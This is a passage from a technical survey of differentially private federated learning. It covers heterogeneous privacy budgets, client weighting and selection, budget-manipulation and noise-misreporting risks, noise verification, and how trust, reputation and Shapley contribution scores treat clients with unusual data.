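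Here each client's update already contains its own noise before the updates are combined, so the weights that minimise the total noise are proportional to 1/variance. The affine estimator weights clients in proportion to ε instead, but it adds noise only after the weighting. Suppose two clients train in the same way, one with ε = 3 and the other with ε = 1, and their updates have noise variances of 1 and 9. A plain average has a noise variance of 2.5. Weighting by ε reduces it to 1.125, and weighting by 1/variance reduces it to 0.9.

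Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024) show in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* that the budget is also an unreliable guide to how noisy an update is. If a client halves its batch size and keeps the same noise multiplier, the noise in each averaged gradient has four times the variance, and the client takes twice as many steps to get through its data, so the noise variance of its update is eight times as large. A smaller batch allows a somewhat lower multiplier, which offsets part of the increase, but two clients with the same ε can still send updates with very different amounts of noise.

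Projected federated averaging (PFA), an earlier method by Liu, Lou and colleagues, relies on declared budgets. As Malekmohammadi and colleagues describe it, the server sorts clients into a "public" group with large budgets and a "private" group with small ones. It uses the public group's cleaner updates to find the main directions in which the model is moving, then projects the private group's noisier updates onto them.

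Suppose the public updates all point along the first of two coordinates, and a private client sends (0.6, 5.0), where the 5.0 is mostly noise. Projecting this update onto the first coordinate gives (0.6, 0). In a model with millions of parameters, nearly all the noise lies outside the few directions the server keeps, so projection can remove most of it. It also removes any real information outside those directions.

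Robust-HDP, the method Malekmohammadi and colleagues propose, estimates the noise in clients' updates from the updates themselves. The server arranges the updates as the columns of a matrix and uses robust principal component analysis to split it into a low-rank part, whose columns are all combinations of a few shared patterns, and a part that should be sparse, with most of its content in a few columns. The server treats the first part as signal and the second as noise. The squared length of each column in the noise part estimates how noisy that client's update is, and the server weights the client in inverse proportion to this estimate.

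The split works best if honest clients send similar updates and a minority of those updates are much noisier than the rest. In one simulated group of 20 clients, 14 had far less noise than the other six. For a CIFAR-10 model with 11 million parameters, the server could estimate the weights well from 200,000 of those parameters.

Robust-HDP's noise estimates were very accurate in a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The 20 clients had budgets spread evenly between 0.2 and 2 and used batches of different sizes. After the first round, the combined update had a noise variance of 25.6 when the server weighted clients by dataset size, 4.6 when it weighted them by ε, and 0.39 when it used Robust-HDP. The last figure is the same, to two decimal places, as if the server had known the true noise levels. A client cannot increase its weight by overstating its budget, because the method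 does not use declared budgets.

Robust-HDP also had the highest average accuracy in the main tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the clients had similar data. Its advantage shrank on MNIST when 60 clients each held at most eight of the ten digits. In that test, it came first for five of nine budget distributions, once by only 0.03 percentage points, and PFA came first for three. Every client also had the same batch size, which removed one source of the uneven noise that Robust-HDP exploits, so uneven data may explain only part of the change. The data held by a children's hospital and a cancer clinic would differ much more than the data held by these clients.

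### Choosing which clients take part, and when

A server can also reduce noise by requesting fewer updates from noisier clients. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, work out how far to reduce these requests when clients add their own noise and the privacy guarantee covers individual records. They assume the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about clients from their updates. Before training, each client reports its budget and dataset size.

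The server then chooses a selection probability for each client by balancing two sources of error. Selecting clients in proportion to their data keeps the training objective unbiased, and any other choice favours some clients' data. But each client also adds an error that grows with the square of its selection probability, and this error is larger for clients with strict budgets or little data. The resulting optimisation problem is convex, so standard software can find the best probabilities. A client that is selected less often can also add less noise in each round, because its budget has to cover fewer rounds.

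Xu and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and privacy budgets between 0 and 1. When 30% of each client's data was a random sample and the rest came from a few classes, their method reached 68.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 17.9% when clients were selected by dataset size and 17.0% when those with the largest training losses were selected. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 54.8%, 16.3% and 15.4%. On CIFAR-10, where most budgets were near 10, their method reached 32.4% and both alternatives stayed below 23%.

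The differences are large, but both alternatives ignore privacy budgets, and on the first two datasets they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The results are good evidence that a server should take budgets into account when it selects clients, but they do not show that this optimisation beats a simpler budget-based rule, such as dropping every client whose budget is below a threshold.

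Most methods spread a client's budget evenly over training. Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, save part of it for later rounds. A model tends to learn coarse features early in training, and it can learn them despite a lot of noise. It learns finer details later, when less noisy updates are more useful.

The method gives client-level privacy and is meant to protect clients from each other. The server is trusted, but the clients jointly add the noise, as in distributed differential privacy. Each client begins with "saving" rounds, in which the server samples it less often than usual. It then switches to "spending" rounds, with the usual sampling rate and less noise relative to its clipping norm.

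The Rényi loss depends on the square of the sampling rate, so a client that the server samples half as often uses only a quarter as much budget per round. If a client halves its rate for the first ten of 20 rounds, it has more than 80% of its Rényi budget left for the last ten, compared with half if it had used its budget evenly.

The schedule depends only on the budgets and is fixed before training starts, so it reveals nothing further about the data unless the budgets do. Kiani and colleagues show in theory that clients with strict budgets can gain more from uneven spending than clients with lax ones. They also report that uneven spending gives higher accuracy than even spending, including when the evenly spent budgets are personal, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an income-prediction dataset.

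### When a strict budget covers rare data

Most of these experiments assign budgets without regard to the data, but a client may well want strict privacy because its data are unusual. Boenisch and colleagues tested a similar case on CIFAR-10 by giving all the records in one class a separate budget and keeping the other nine classes at ε = 2. The table shows the accuracy on the class whose budget they changed.

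| Class | ε = 3 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 67.8% | 55.2% | 25.8% |
| Cars | 80.8% | 72.8% | 46.1% |
| Cats | 52.9% | 32.6% | 6.7% |

Cats make up a tenth of the photos in this dataset, but with the strict budget the model recognised them less often than random guessing would. Accuracy over all ten classes fell only from about 54.8% to 53.5%, partly because the other classes improved slightly, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that the model had almost stopped recognising cats.

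Personal sampling has this effect because it keeps data with strict privacy budgets out of most rounds. If the server draws a client with probability 0.0067, as in the earlier example, the client takes part in about three of 420 rounds and has a 6% chance of never taking part. Xu and colleagues prove that their selection rule gives every client a nonzero chance of being drawn, but that chance can be very small. A client with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per draw would probably not appear in 1,000 draws.

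Saving budget for later also means that clients with strict privacy budgets take part less often at first. They later take part at the ordinary rate, which gives the model a better chance of learning from them before training ends, though few rounds may remain.

Personal clipping keeps a client with a strict privacy budget eligible for sampling but reduces how much it can contribute. A model usually predicts rare cases badly, which tends to make their gradients large, so a low clipping norm shrinks these gradients more than those from common cases.

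Weighting raises a similar problem. Aldaghri and colleagues tested a version of it on MNIST, with each client holding a single digit. When the 5% of clients who opted out of privacy were chosen at random, FedHDP raised the shared model's accuracy from 88.8% to 92.5% with r = 0.01. When those clients all held sevens, the best reported result was a rise from 88.9% to 90.4%, with r = 0.1. The private clients then held every example of the other nine digits, so the server needed to give them more weight despite their noise. To choose r well, a federated server would have to know which clients hold data that nobody else has, and it normally does not.

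Methods that rely on a shared pattern can discard rare data more completely. If only private clinics treat a disease, PFA may project away most of the information about it in their updates, because the public updates do not point in that direction. Robust-HDP treats whatever does not fit the shared pattern as noise, so it could give a low weight to a clinic with unusual patients even if that clinic had accepted a lax budget. Malekmohammadi and colleagues expect the method to work only when there are enough clients and their data differ moderately.

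A client can recover part of the lost accuracy by adapting the shared model to its own data. This uses none of its privacy budget, because the adapted model never leaves the client. In FedHDP's test on handwritten digits, adaptation raised the private clients' average accuracy on their own data from 85.4% to 93.8%. A clinic that treats a rare disease could benefit in the same way, but its adapted model would not help another clinic seeing its first patient with the disease.

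## Misstated and coordinated privacy budgets

The privacy risk a contributor faces at a given personal budget ε can change with the budgets other contributors choose. A client that adds its own noise also may not add the amount it declared.

### Strict neighbours

Under personal sampling, each contributor's sampling rate depends on everyone's budgets, because the rates must average to a fixed value. The table uses the earlier example, where the lax group's rate is twice the strict group's and the average is 0.01, and varies only the share of strict contributors.

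| Share of strict contributors | Strict group's rate | Lax group's rate | Noise multiplier, compared with everyone being strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0053 | 0.0105 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.0091 | 0.0182 | 0.91 |

When strict contributors make up 90% of the total instead of half, the lax group's sampling rate q rises from 0.0133 to 0.0182, although nobody in that group has changed their budget. The noise multiplier σ rises in the same proportion, so q/σ and the simple bound on the Rényi loss stay the same, but the exact loss depends on q and σ separately.

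*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that two mechanisms can meet the same (ε, δ) pair and still give different guarantees at other values of ε. For each ε, a mechanism has a smallest δ that satisfies the definition of differential privacy, and these pairs form a curve. The software sets each contributor's sampling rate to meet only one pair, so the rest of the curve can differ between mechanisms.

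For example, two mechanisms can both guarantee ε = 1 with δ = 0.01. The first prints a person's record with probability 1% and otherwise ignores it. The second adds Gaussian noise to a statistic. An attacker's advantage is the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. The best possible advantage is 1 percentage point against the first mechanism and about 21 points against the second. However, the first is worse in one respect, because it sometimes exposes a person with certainty.

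Similarly, if training samples a record rarely and adds little noise, the record's privacy loss varies a lot between training runs. A very small δ limits the loss in the worst runs, which forces the typical loss to be low. Sampling the record more often with more noise makes the loss vary less, so a typical run can leak more before the worst runs reach the limit.

Kaiser and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes over the data. For records with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², the greatest possible advantage ranged from about 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on the size and budget of the other group.

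A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a mechanism look less private than it is. Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that such a pair allows for very accurate attacks that do not exist against most practical mechanisms. They recommend reporting a Gaussian guarantee, which compares the attacker's task to deciding which of two bell curves, a known distance apart, a sample came from. For DP-SGD, this guarantee describes the whole privacy curve with almost no error.

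### Raising someone else's risk

The effect also appears in trained models. For each record, Kaiser and colleagues compared the outputs of models trained with and without it. Their "privacy score" is the distance between the two average outputs divided by the sum of the two spreads, so a higher score means that membership inference is easier. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and budgets, scores rose significantly in both groups as the strict group grew. The exception was the full MNIST dataset.

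With personal clipping, the trend was about ten times weaker. A contributor's privacy curve then depends on the ratio of the noise to their own clipping norm, and the method holds this ratio constant whatever the others choose. Kaiser and colleagues attribute the small remaining trend to changes in how the model learns.

Someone could exploit this dependence. In the first of two threat models, a central party that runs the training agrees to a maximum ε with each contributor, then gives the target the full budget and everyone else much less. This breaks no agreement, and an auditor who checks only the (ε, δ) pairs would find nothing wrong.

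In the second attack, the central party is honest, but a group of contributors collude by asking for very strict budgets. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of data and four collude, they control 80% of the budgets. The colluders give up no privacy, although the shared model becomes less accurate for them too. Neither attack extracts data, but both make a later membership inference attack easier.

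Kaiser and colleagues tested the central version on records of credit card defaults. They kept the target's budget at ε = 32 and lowered everyone else's in steps from 32 to 4. Testing 1,000 targets took 256,000 models. The attack succeeded against 62% of the targets, raising their privacy scores by as much as 0.5. If the outputs with and without a record vary equally, a rise of 0.5 moves their averages one standard deviation further apart.

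The 62% figure comes from one dataset and an attacker who controls every budget except the target's. A smaller group of colluders should have less effect. Kaiser and colleagues also chose δ = 10⁻¹² partly to make the effect easier to measure. In one of their calculations, the advantage varied by 16 percentage points at that δ but by 7 at δ = 10⁻³.

These experiments applied the sampling rule to individual records in central training. Lange and colleagues' method applies the same rule to whole clients, so it has the same dependence, but the size of the effect for clients is unknown.

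Letting the batch size vary would not solve the problem if the server still chose the shared noise after seeing the budgets. If it based the noise on the smallest or largest budget, a single contributor could change everyone's risk. If the server fixed the noise in advance, each person's rate would depend only on their own budget, but the server could no longer control the batch size.

### A limit on the excess risk

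Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number, Δ̄, to each contributor's guarantee. It limits how far the contributor's risk can move from what it would be in ordinary training, with that contributor's ε and δ applied to everyone.

With Δ̄ = 0.05, an attacker can reduce each of its two error rates by at most 5 percentage points below the baseline. Suppose the best attacker against the baseline wrongly identifies 25% of non-members as members and misses 40% of members, an advantage of 35 points. An attacker against the personalised system that wrongly identifies only 20% of non-members must still miss at least 35% of members. The advantage can therefore rise to at most 45 points, whatever budgets other people choose.

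To keep this promise, the server must reject sampling rates that would exceed the limit. It can then add public data with a budget that restores the balance, or switch to personal clipping. In Boenisch and colleagues' tests, clipping did about as well as sampling, although Kaiser and colleagues expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat. Clipping looks like the simpler remedy where it matches sampling.

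The extra number is quick to compute, but contributors must also understand it. It limits only the excess over the baseline, so a person who accepted ε = 32 may still face a high risk. Kaiser and colleagues regard a complete, practical defence as an open problem.

### Too much noise

When clients add their own noise, each gets the full privacy benefit of adding more, while everyone shares the loss of accuracy. Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, model this as a game in which each client weighs its own privacy loss against the shared model's error. If the clients are identical and a second-order error term is ignored, their equations imply that each of n clients adds √n times as much noise as would be best for the group. With 100 clients, each adds ten times as much, and the combined total of privacy loss and error across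 clients is about five times its minimum. Hong and Duan prove that the ratio of this total to its minimum has no upper limit.

The server cannot simply reject the noisiest updates, because an honest client with little data may send them too. If a client averages n clipped records and adds Gaussian noise for a budget of ε, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to 1/(nε). An honest client with 100 records and ε = 0.5 therefore adds as much noise as a client with 1,000 records that declares ε = 0.5 but uses 0.05. Robust-HDP may be able to estimate how noisy both updates are, but the server cannot tell from that estimate whether the noise comes from a small dataset or a misstated budget.

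Tang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing differential privacy in federated learning via long-term contribution incentives*, instead use performance over many rounds to identify "rogue" clients, which secretly add extra noise. Early in training, rogue clients send models that perform badly, but so do honest clients with scarce data, and discarding both would make the shared model less general. Over a longer period, the two kinds of client show different patterns of performance. The paper's system, ReFL, uses these patterns to give each client a reputation, and gives less weight to clients it identifies as rogue.

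Tang and colleagues report that, when rogue clients are present, their method's accuracy is 0.77% to 81.71% higher than that of existing private methods. If these figures are percentage points, the competing method was at most 18.3% accurate where the gain was largest, so the upper figure reflects a near-total failure of that method. Tang and colleagues' method also needs a long record for each client, so it suits hospitals better than phones that take part once.

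A faster check can wrongly exclude honest clients. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) requires each client to keep its budget within an allowed range. The server scores how well each update agrees with the overall direction of training and treats outliers as evidence of a false budget, without measuring the noise itself. It combines this score with a check on whether the client's speed matches its declared computing resources, then removes clients whose reliability falls below a threshold.

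When all 100 clients had similar data, this removed all ten dishonest clients and no honest ones. The table shows average results for non-IID data.

| Dataset | Reliability threshold | Dishonest clients kept | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Income prediction | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Income prediction | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

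At the highest threshold for income prediction, the system removed as many honest clients as dishonest ones.

Hong and Duan instead propose charging each client according to the squared distance between its parameters and the average, then refunding a fixed amount so that the charges balance on average. In their model, every client does best by adding the socially optimal amount of noise, and the server doesn't have to check. But their equations for the expected charge include only the clients' noise, as if their updates were otherwise identical. With non-IID data, a clinic with unusual patients would pay more even if it added the right amount of noise.

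### Too little noise

A client can also add less noise than it promised. This improves the shared model, and some servers would give the client's update more weight. A person who does this on their own phone mainly risks their own data, but a hospital that does it puts its patients' data at risk, and those patients may have agreed to take part because of the declared ε.

In distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a share of the total noise, so a client that adds too little weakens the others' protection as well as its own. Colluding clients can weaken the others' protection even if they add their full shares, because they know what they added and can subtract it from the published result. If ten clients add equal amounts of noise and three collude, only 70% of the noise variance still protects the other seven.

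*Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the resulting choice between accepting weaker privacy and having every client add more noise. In this example, each client would need to add noise with about 1.43 times the usual variance, which makes the model less accurate even if nobody colludes.

### Paying for looser budgets

Some systems try to reduce noise by paying clients to accept a larger budget. *QI-DPFL* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) divides a payment among clients in each round in proportion to their budgets. It uses a variant of differential privacy with a budget ρ, where a larger ρ again means weaker privacy.

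Suppose two identical clients share a payment of 100 in proportion to their privacy budgets ρ, and each unit of ρ costs a client 10 in lost privacy. Ignoring other costs, both will choose ρ = 2.5, which earns each client 50 at a privacy cost of 25. If both halved their budgets, each would still earn 50 and the privacy cost would fall to 12.5. But a client that halved its budget alone would earn only about 33, so neither has a reason to do so. The server receives less noise because the clients compete for the payment by giving up privacy.

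This formula assumes that the server knows how much each client values privacy. *JSAM* (2026) instead describes a mechanism that gets clients to reveal their privacy costs, which the server uses to choose clients and set payments. As Ghosh and Roth showed for data auctions, a stated cost can itself reveal private information.

In both designs, the budget a client accepts depends on the payment as well as on how much privacy it wants. A hospital may also receive the money while its patients lose privacy. Paying by declared budget also tempts clients to declare a large ρ, collect the larger share and then add as much noise as a small ρ would require.

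### What a server can verify

A server can test the noise statistically if the noise makes up nearly all of each update. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) achieve this in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* by having clients use batches of about 8 or 16 records, scale each record's contribution to length 1 and send an update after every step.

In a model with 100,000 parameters, a batch of 16 and noise with standard deviation 1 on each coordinate of the sum, the records contribute a vector of length at most 16, while the noise has a length of about 316. The squared length of the noise almost always falls within 1.3% of 100,000, and adding the records barely changes it. A client whose noise is 2% too strong or too weak will almost certainly fail a test of this squared length. A second test checks whether the coordinates follow the expected bell curve.

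Passing these tests does not establish ε, because ε also depends on how often each record is used in training. With batches of 16, a client with 1,600 records uses each record at a rate of 1%, while a client with 160 records uses each at a rate of 10%. The two clients can add identical noise and have very different privacy losses, and the server cannot count their records. An update made entirely of noise can also pass, as can a harmful update with the right amount of noise added. Xiang and colleagues use a second filter for such updates.

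Noise can also have the right variance but give no protection. Suppose a computer stores numbers in steps of 0.001, draws noise in whole steps and then doubles it. The noise is always an even number of steps, so an odd result shows that the true answer was odd. Fu and Wang exploited this kind of flaw in two published systems, including one for federated learning, and identified the underlying dataset almost every time. Checking each source of noise separately can also miss a flaw. *VDDP* (2025) gives a case in which each server's noise has the correct distribution, but the noise cancels out when combined.

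Cryptography allows a client to prove that it followed the prescribed procedure without revealing its data. *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020) uses such proofs to show that a user's noise comes from the required distribution. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) also prevents clients from choosing noise that suits them. The client first commits to its data and a secret random number, so it cannot change them later. The server then sends its own random number. The client generates the noise from both numbers and proves that it did so correctly.

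The client commits to a hidden random number before the server picks its own, and the result depends on the sum of the two. Neither side can choose the outcome, but the client can still leave after seeing it. This protocol counts simple answers from many people, which is much easier than proving that each step of training a neural network was done correctly.

These proofs also do not show that the data are genuine. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) addresses this with a trusted environment on each client's device, so the server has to trust that environment instead of the client. Without such a check, a client could relabel every 7 as a 1 and still prove that it had added the right noise to the resulting update.

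## How trust, reputation and contribution scores are computed

A server judges whether a client's update helps or harms the model by computing a score from what it can observe. A trust score rates a client's update in one round, a reputation score accumulates these ratings over time, and a contribution score estimates how much the client improved the shared model.

*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes trust, one party's belief about how another will behave, from trustworthiness, the quality that would justify that belief. A server can compute only trust, and may misjudge a trustworthy client.

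### Agreement, usefulness, consistency and honesty

A score can estimate how closely a client agrees with the others, how useful its updates are to the model, how consistently it behaves over time, or how honest it is. Formulas exist for the first three, but no formula measures honesty directly, so designers infer it from the other three.

A client's honesty, consistency, agreement with other clients and usefulness can vary separately. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease is honest and consistent if its records are correct and its updates change little from round to round. Its agreement is low because its updates look unlike those of other clients, and its usefulness depends on whether the doctors who will use the model see patients with the disease. An attacker that sends updates close to the average, with a small push towards a backdoor, has high agreement but is dishonest.

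A client's usefulness depends on which property of the shared model is measured. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored each client's effect on four properties: accuracy, equal treatment of social groups, tolerance of random noise in the inputs, and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. In tests with groups of four and 20 clients on images, film reviews and census records, the four sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, and some clients that raised accuracy made the model worse in other ways.

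### An example with four hospitals

Suppose four honest hospitals train a model with two parameters, starting from (0, 0). The first parameter determines predictions for ordinary patients and the second for patients with a rare disease. Ideally, both would equal 4. Hospitals 1 to 3 see almost no patients with the disease, so the second number in their updates is mostly random. Hospital 4 sees only patients with the disease. With equal weights, the average update is (3, 1).

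The model's error on each group of patients is the squared gap between that group's parameter and 4. The loss on a test set is the average of these errors over its patients.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, −1) | (0, 4) |
| Distance from the average | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Cosine with the average | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
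| Leave-one-out score, 10% rare cases in the test set | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Leave-one-out score, 50% rare cases in the test set | 0.39 | −0.56 | −1.39 | 3.00 |
| Reputation after 20 such rounds | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

### Comparing a client with the others

The simplest trust score is the distance ‖uᵢ − ū‖ between client i's update uᵢ and the average update ū. The reasoning is that most clients are honest and an attacker has to send a different update to move the model. Hospital 4 is almost twice as far from the average as any other client.

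An extreme update also pulls the average towards itself. Krum, a robust aggregation rule, avoids this by scoring each client on the sum of the squared distances from its update to its nearest neighbours, with lower scores being better. With four clients and one assumed attacker, Krum uses only the closest neighbour. Hospitals 1 to 3 then each score 1, and hospital 4 scores 25.

Cosine similarity compares directions instead:

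cos(uᵢ, ū) = (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖).

The cosine similarity between two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by ten does not change this value, so the score does not detect oversized updates.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) tested a cosine-based score called ADP. ADP averages 1 − cos(uᵢ, ū) over all rounds so far to get θ, then converts θ to a score of (1 − e^(−1/θ)) / (1 + e^(−1/θ)). Hospital 4 would have θ = 0.68 and a score of 0.62, while the other three would score above 0.99.

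*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with scoring clients by their agreement with the combined model: two models can be closely aligned and still behave very differently, and the combined model is a poor reference if malicious updates went into it. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that when clients hold different data, one with complementary knowledge tends to be worth more than one that resembles the rest. An agreement score would instead favour the client that resembles the rest.

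### Comparing a client with the server

The system in *FLTrust* (2020) replaces the average with an update that the server computes itself. The server collects a small clean "root dataset", by default 100 examples, and trains the current model on it in every round, as if it were a client. If the result is g₀, client i's trust score is

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, g₀)).

The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. Rescaling stops a long update from dominating. The floor of zero on trust scores removes updates that point away from the server's own. Without the floor, the error rate on MNIST rose from 5% to 28% even though no client was malicious.

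This score does not require an honest majority, but it depends on the contents of the root dataset. If the root dataset contains only ordinary patients, g₀ points along (1, 0), so hospital 4's cosine is 0 and its data are excluded from training. If half the root dataset's patients have the disease and g₀ points along (1, 1), hospital 4 scores 0.71, the same as hospital 2.

The same dependence appears with real images in the *FLTrust* experiments. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 18% when each of the ten classes supplied a tenth of the root dataset, and 21% when one class supplied 60%. When one class supplied 80%, again without any attacker, the error rate reached 90%, which is no better than guessing.

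### Testing an update on data

A server with a test set can measure whether an update helps. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score a gradient u by

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where x is the current model, f is the loss on a few examples that the server holds, γ is the learning rate and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms give the reduction in loss. The last term penalises large gradients, because a small bad one does little harm and the good ones can cancel it. The server ranks the clients, discards a fixed number from the bottom and averages the rest. It draws its examples after the gradients arrive, so a client cannot tailor its gradient to them.

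In theory, one example per round is enough if the examples represent the whole population, and the experiments used four. For clients whose data differ, Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training set, which a federated server does not have.

In the four-hospital example, the clients' ranking depends on the share of rare cases in the test set. With 10% rare cases, and ignoring the size penalty, hospital 4's update alone lowers the loss from its starting value of 16 by only 1.6, while each of the others alone lowers it by 13.5 to 15.1. A server that discards the lowest-ranked client will therefore discard hospital 4. With 50% rare cases, hospital 3 ranks last and hospital 4 ties with hospital 2.

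### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The Zeno score considers each update alone. A leave-one-out score measures what the group would lose without the client:

LOO(i) = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i),

where v is the model's accuracy, or its loss with the sign reversed. Without hospital 4, the average update would be (4, 0), which is perfect for ordinary patients and useless for the rest. With 10% rare cases in the test set, hospital 4 therefore scores −0.20, although its update on its own improves the model. With 50% it has by far the highest score. The sign changes when 12.5% of the test patients have the disease, so whoever assembles the test set decides whether this hospital counts as a contributor or a burden.

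Leave-one-out also undervalues clients whose data overlap. If two hospitals hold the same records, removing either costs almost nothing and both score near zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging a client's added value over every group it could join:

SV(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|).

The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups that have the same size as S. Equivalently, each client's value is the average improvement when it joins, taken over every order in which the clients can join one at a time.

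In an example from Liu and colleagues, A, B and C work on a project worth 100 points. Alone, A or B would earn 50 and C would earn 10. A and B together would earn 60, but either of them with C would earn 90. Although C would earn the least alone, leave-one-out scoring ranks C highest, with 40 points against 10 each for A and B. The Shapley values are 35 each for A and B and 30 for C.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions. The scores add up to the total value, a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero, interchangeable clients get equal scores, and scores for separate tasks can be added together. A biased test set can still skew the scores. Hospital 4's Shapley value is about −0.4 when rare cases make up 10% of the test set and 4.7 when they make up 50%.

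An exact calculation requires a model for every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten clients. GTG-Shapley, the approximation that Liu and colleagues introduced, reduces this cost in several steps:

1. The server stores each client's update and builds a group's model by adding the stored updates to the current model, so nobody has to retrain.
2. It skips any round in which the shared model barely improved.
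3. It samples joining orders instead of trying them all, and rotates the clients through the first places, where most of the improvement occurs.
4. It stops partway through an order once the remaining clients could add almost nothing.

In tests with ten clients on MNIST, the estimates stayed within 0.01 of the true Shapley values in every setting except the one where clients held different mixes of digits.

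### When similarity is suspicious

All the comparisons with other clients described so far reward similarity, but FoolsGold penalises it. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold as a defence against attackers who use many fake identities, called sybils. Sybils share a goal, so their updates resemble one another, while honest clients with different data send different updates. FoolsGold therefore treats dissimilarity as a sign of independence.

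The server adds up each client's past updates to get Hᵢ and gives the client the weight

αᵢ = 1 − the largest value of cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) over all other clients j.

An honest client may resemble a sybil by chance, so a "pardoning" step lowers the cosine similarity between two clients when scoring the one that looks less suspicious overall. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and stretches them so that most are near 0 or 1.

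For the four hospitals, this reverses the ranking by agreement. Hospitals 1 to 3 each have a neighbour with a cosine of 0.97, so their weights start at 0.03 and end at 0. Hospital 4's closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.24, and its final weight is 1, so the server would train only on the rare disease.

A model with only two parameters exaggerates how similar honest clients' updates are. In larger models, Fung and colleagues found that the randomness of training batches kept honest clients distinguishable even when they all drew on the same data. Still, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client in one of their tests, which used records of network intrusions. It also performs worst against an attacker working alone, because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates.

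### Building a history

Single-round scores are noisy, so many systems average them over time. The usual method is an exponential average,

rₜ₊₁ = γrₜ + (1 − γ)Eₜ,

where r is the client's reputation, Eₜ is its evaluation in round t and γ (here not a learning rate) sets how slowly old evaluations fade. *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) uses γ = 0.9 and a starting reputation of 0.5. About half the weight then falls on the last seven evaluations. Each evaluation combines the cosine with the total update, how often the client takes part, and how steady the length of its updates is.

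Each reputation in the hospital table is this average applied to the cosines alone. Averaging over more rounds makes the score more stable by cancelling errors that vary from round to round, but it doesn't make the score any fairer, because hospital 4 is unusual in the same way every round. Hospital 4's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.34 over 20 rounds and will settle at 0.32.

New clients have a similar disadvantage at first. In the framework's experiments, honest newcomers needed more than 40 rounds to catch up with established clients when they started with a fixed reputation, and 20 when the server set their starting reputation from their first five rounds. *FedMHAR* (2026), on recognising physical activities from sensor data, adds a minimum trust level so that no client drops out completely.

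Privacy noise makes reputation scores less accurate too. In the same experiments, noise at ε = 2 caused an error of 18.2% in the scores, which smoothing reduced to 12.4%. At ε = 1, the error was 22.3% even after smoothing. If clients choose different privacy budgets, the scores will probably be least accurate for the clients with the strictest budgets.

Another approach uses different steps for gains and losses. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), the server multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one, up to a maximum of 1. Since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, one good round more than makes up for one bad round, whereas Wu and Konstantinidis describe reputation as slow to build and quick to damage. A client that starts with full reputation and alternates between good and bad rounds never falls below 0.85. With a recovery factor of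 1.02, it would take about eight good rounds to make up for a bad one.

Subjective logic also records how much evidence lies behind a reputation. In the version that *PaTAS* (2025) sets out, a client with g good interactions and h bad ones gets three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief b = g / (W + g + h)
- disbelief d = h / (W + g + h)
- uncertainty u = W / (W + g + h)

W is a constant that sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The single-number reputation is b + au, where a is the assumed chance that an unknown client is good.

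With W = 2 and a = 0.5, a newcomer has u = 1 and a reputation of 0.5. A client with four good rounds and one bad round has u = 0.29 and a reputation of 0.71. A client with 80 good rounds and 20 bad rounds has u = 0.02 and a reputation of 0.79. Both clients were good in 80% of their rounds, but a server that also uses u can be more cautious with the shorter record.

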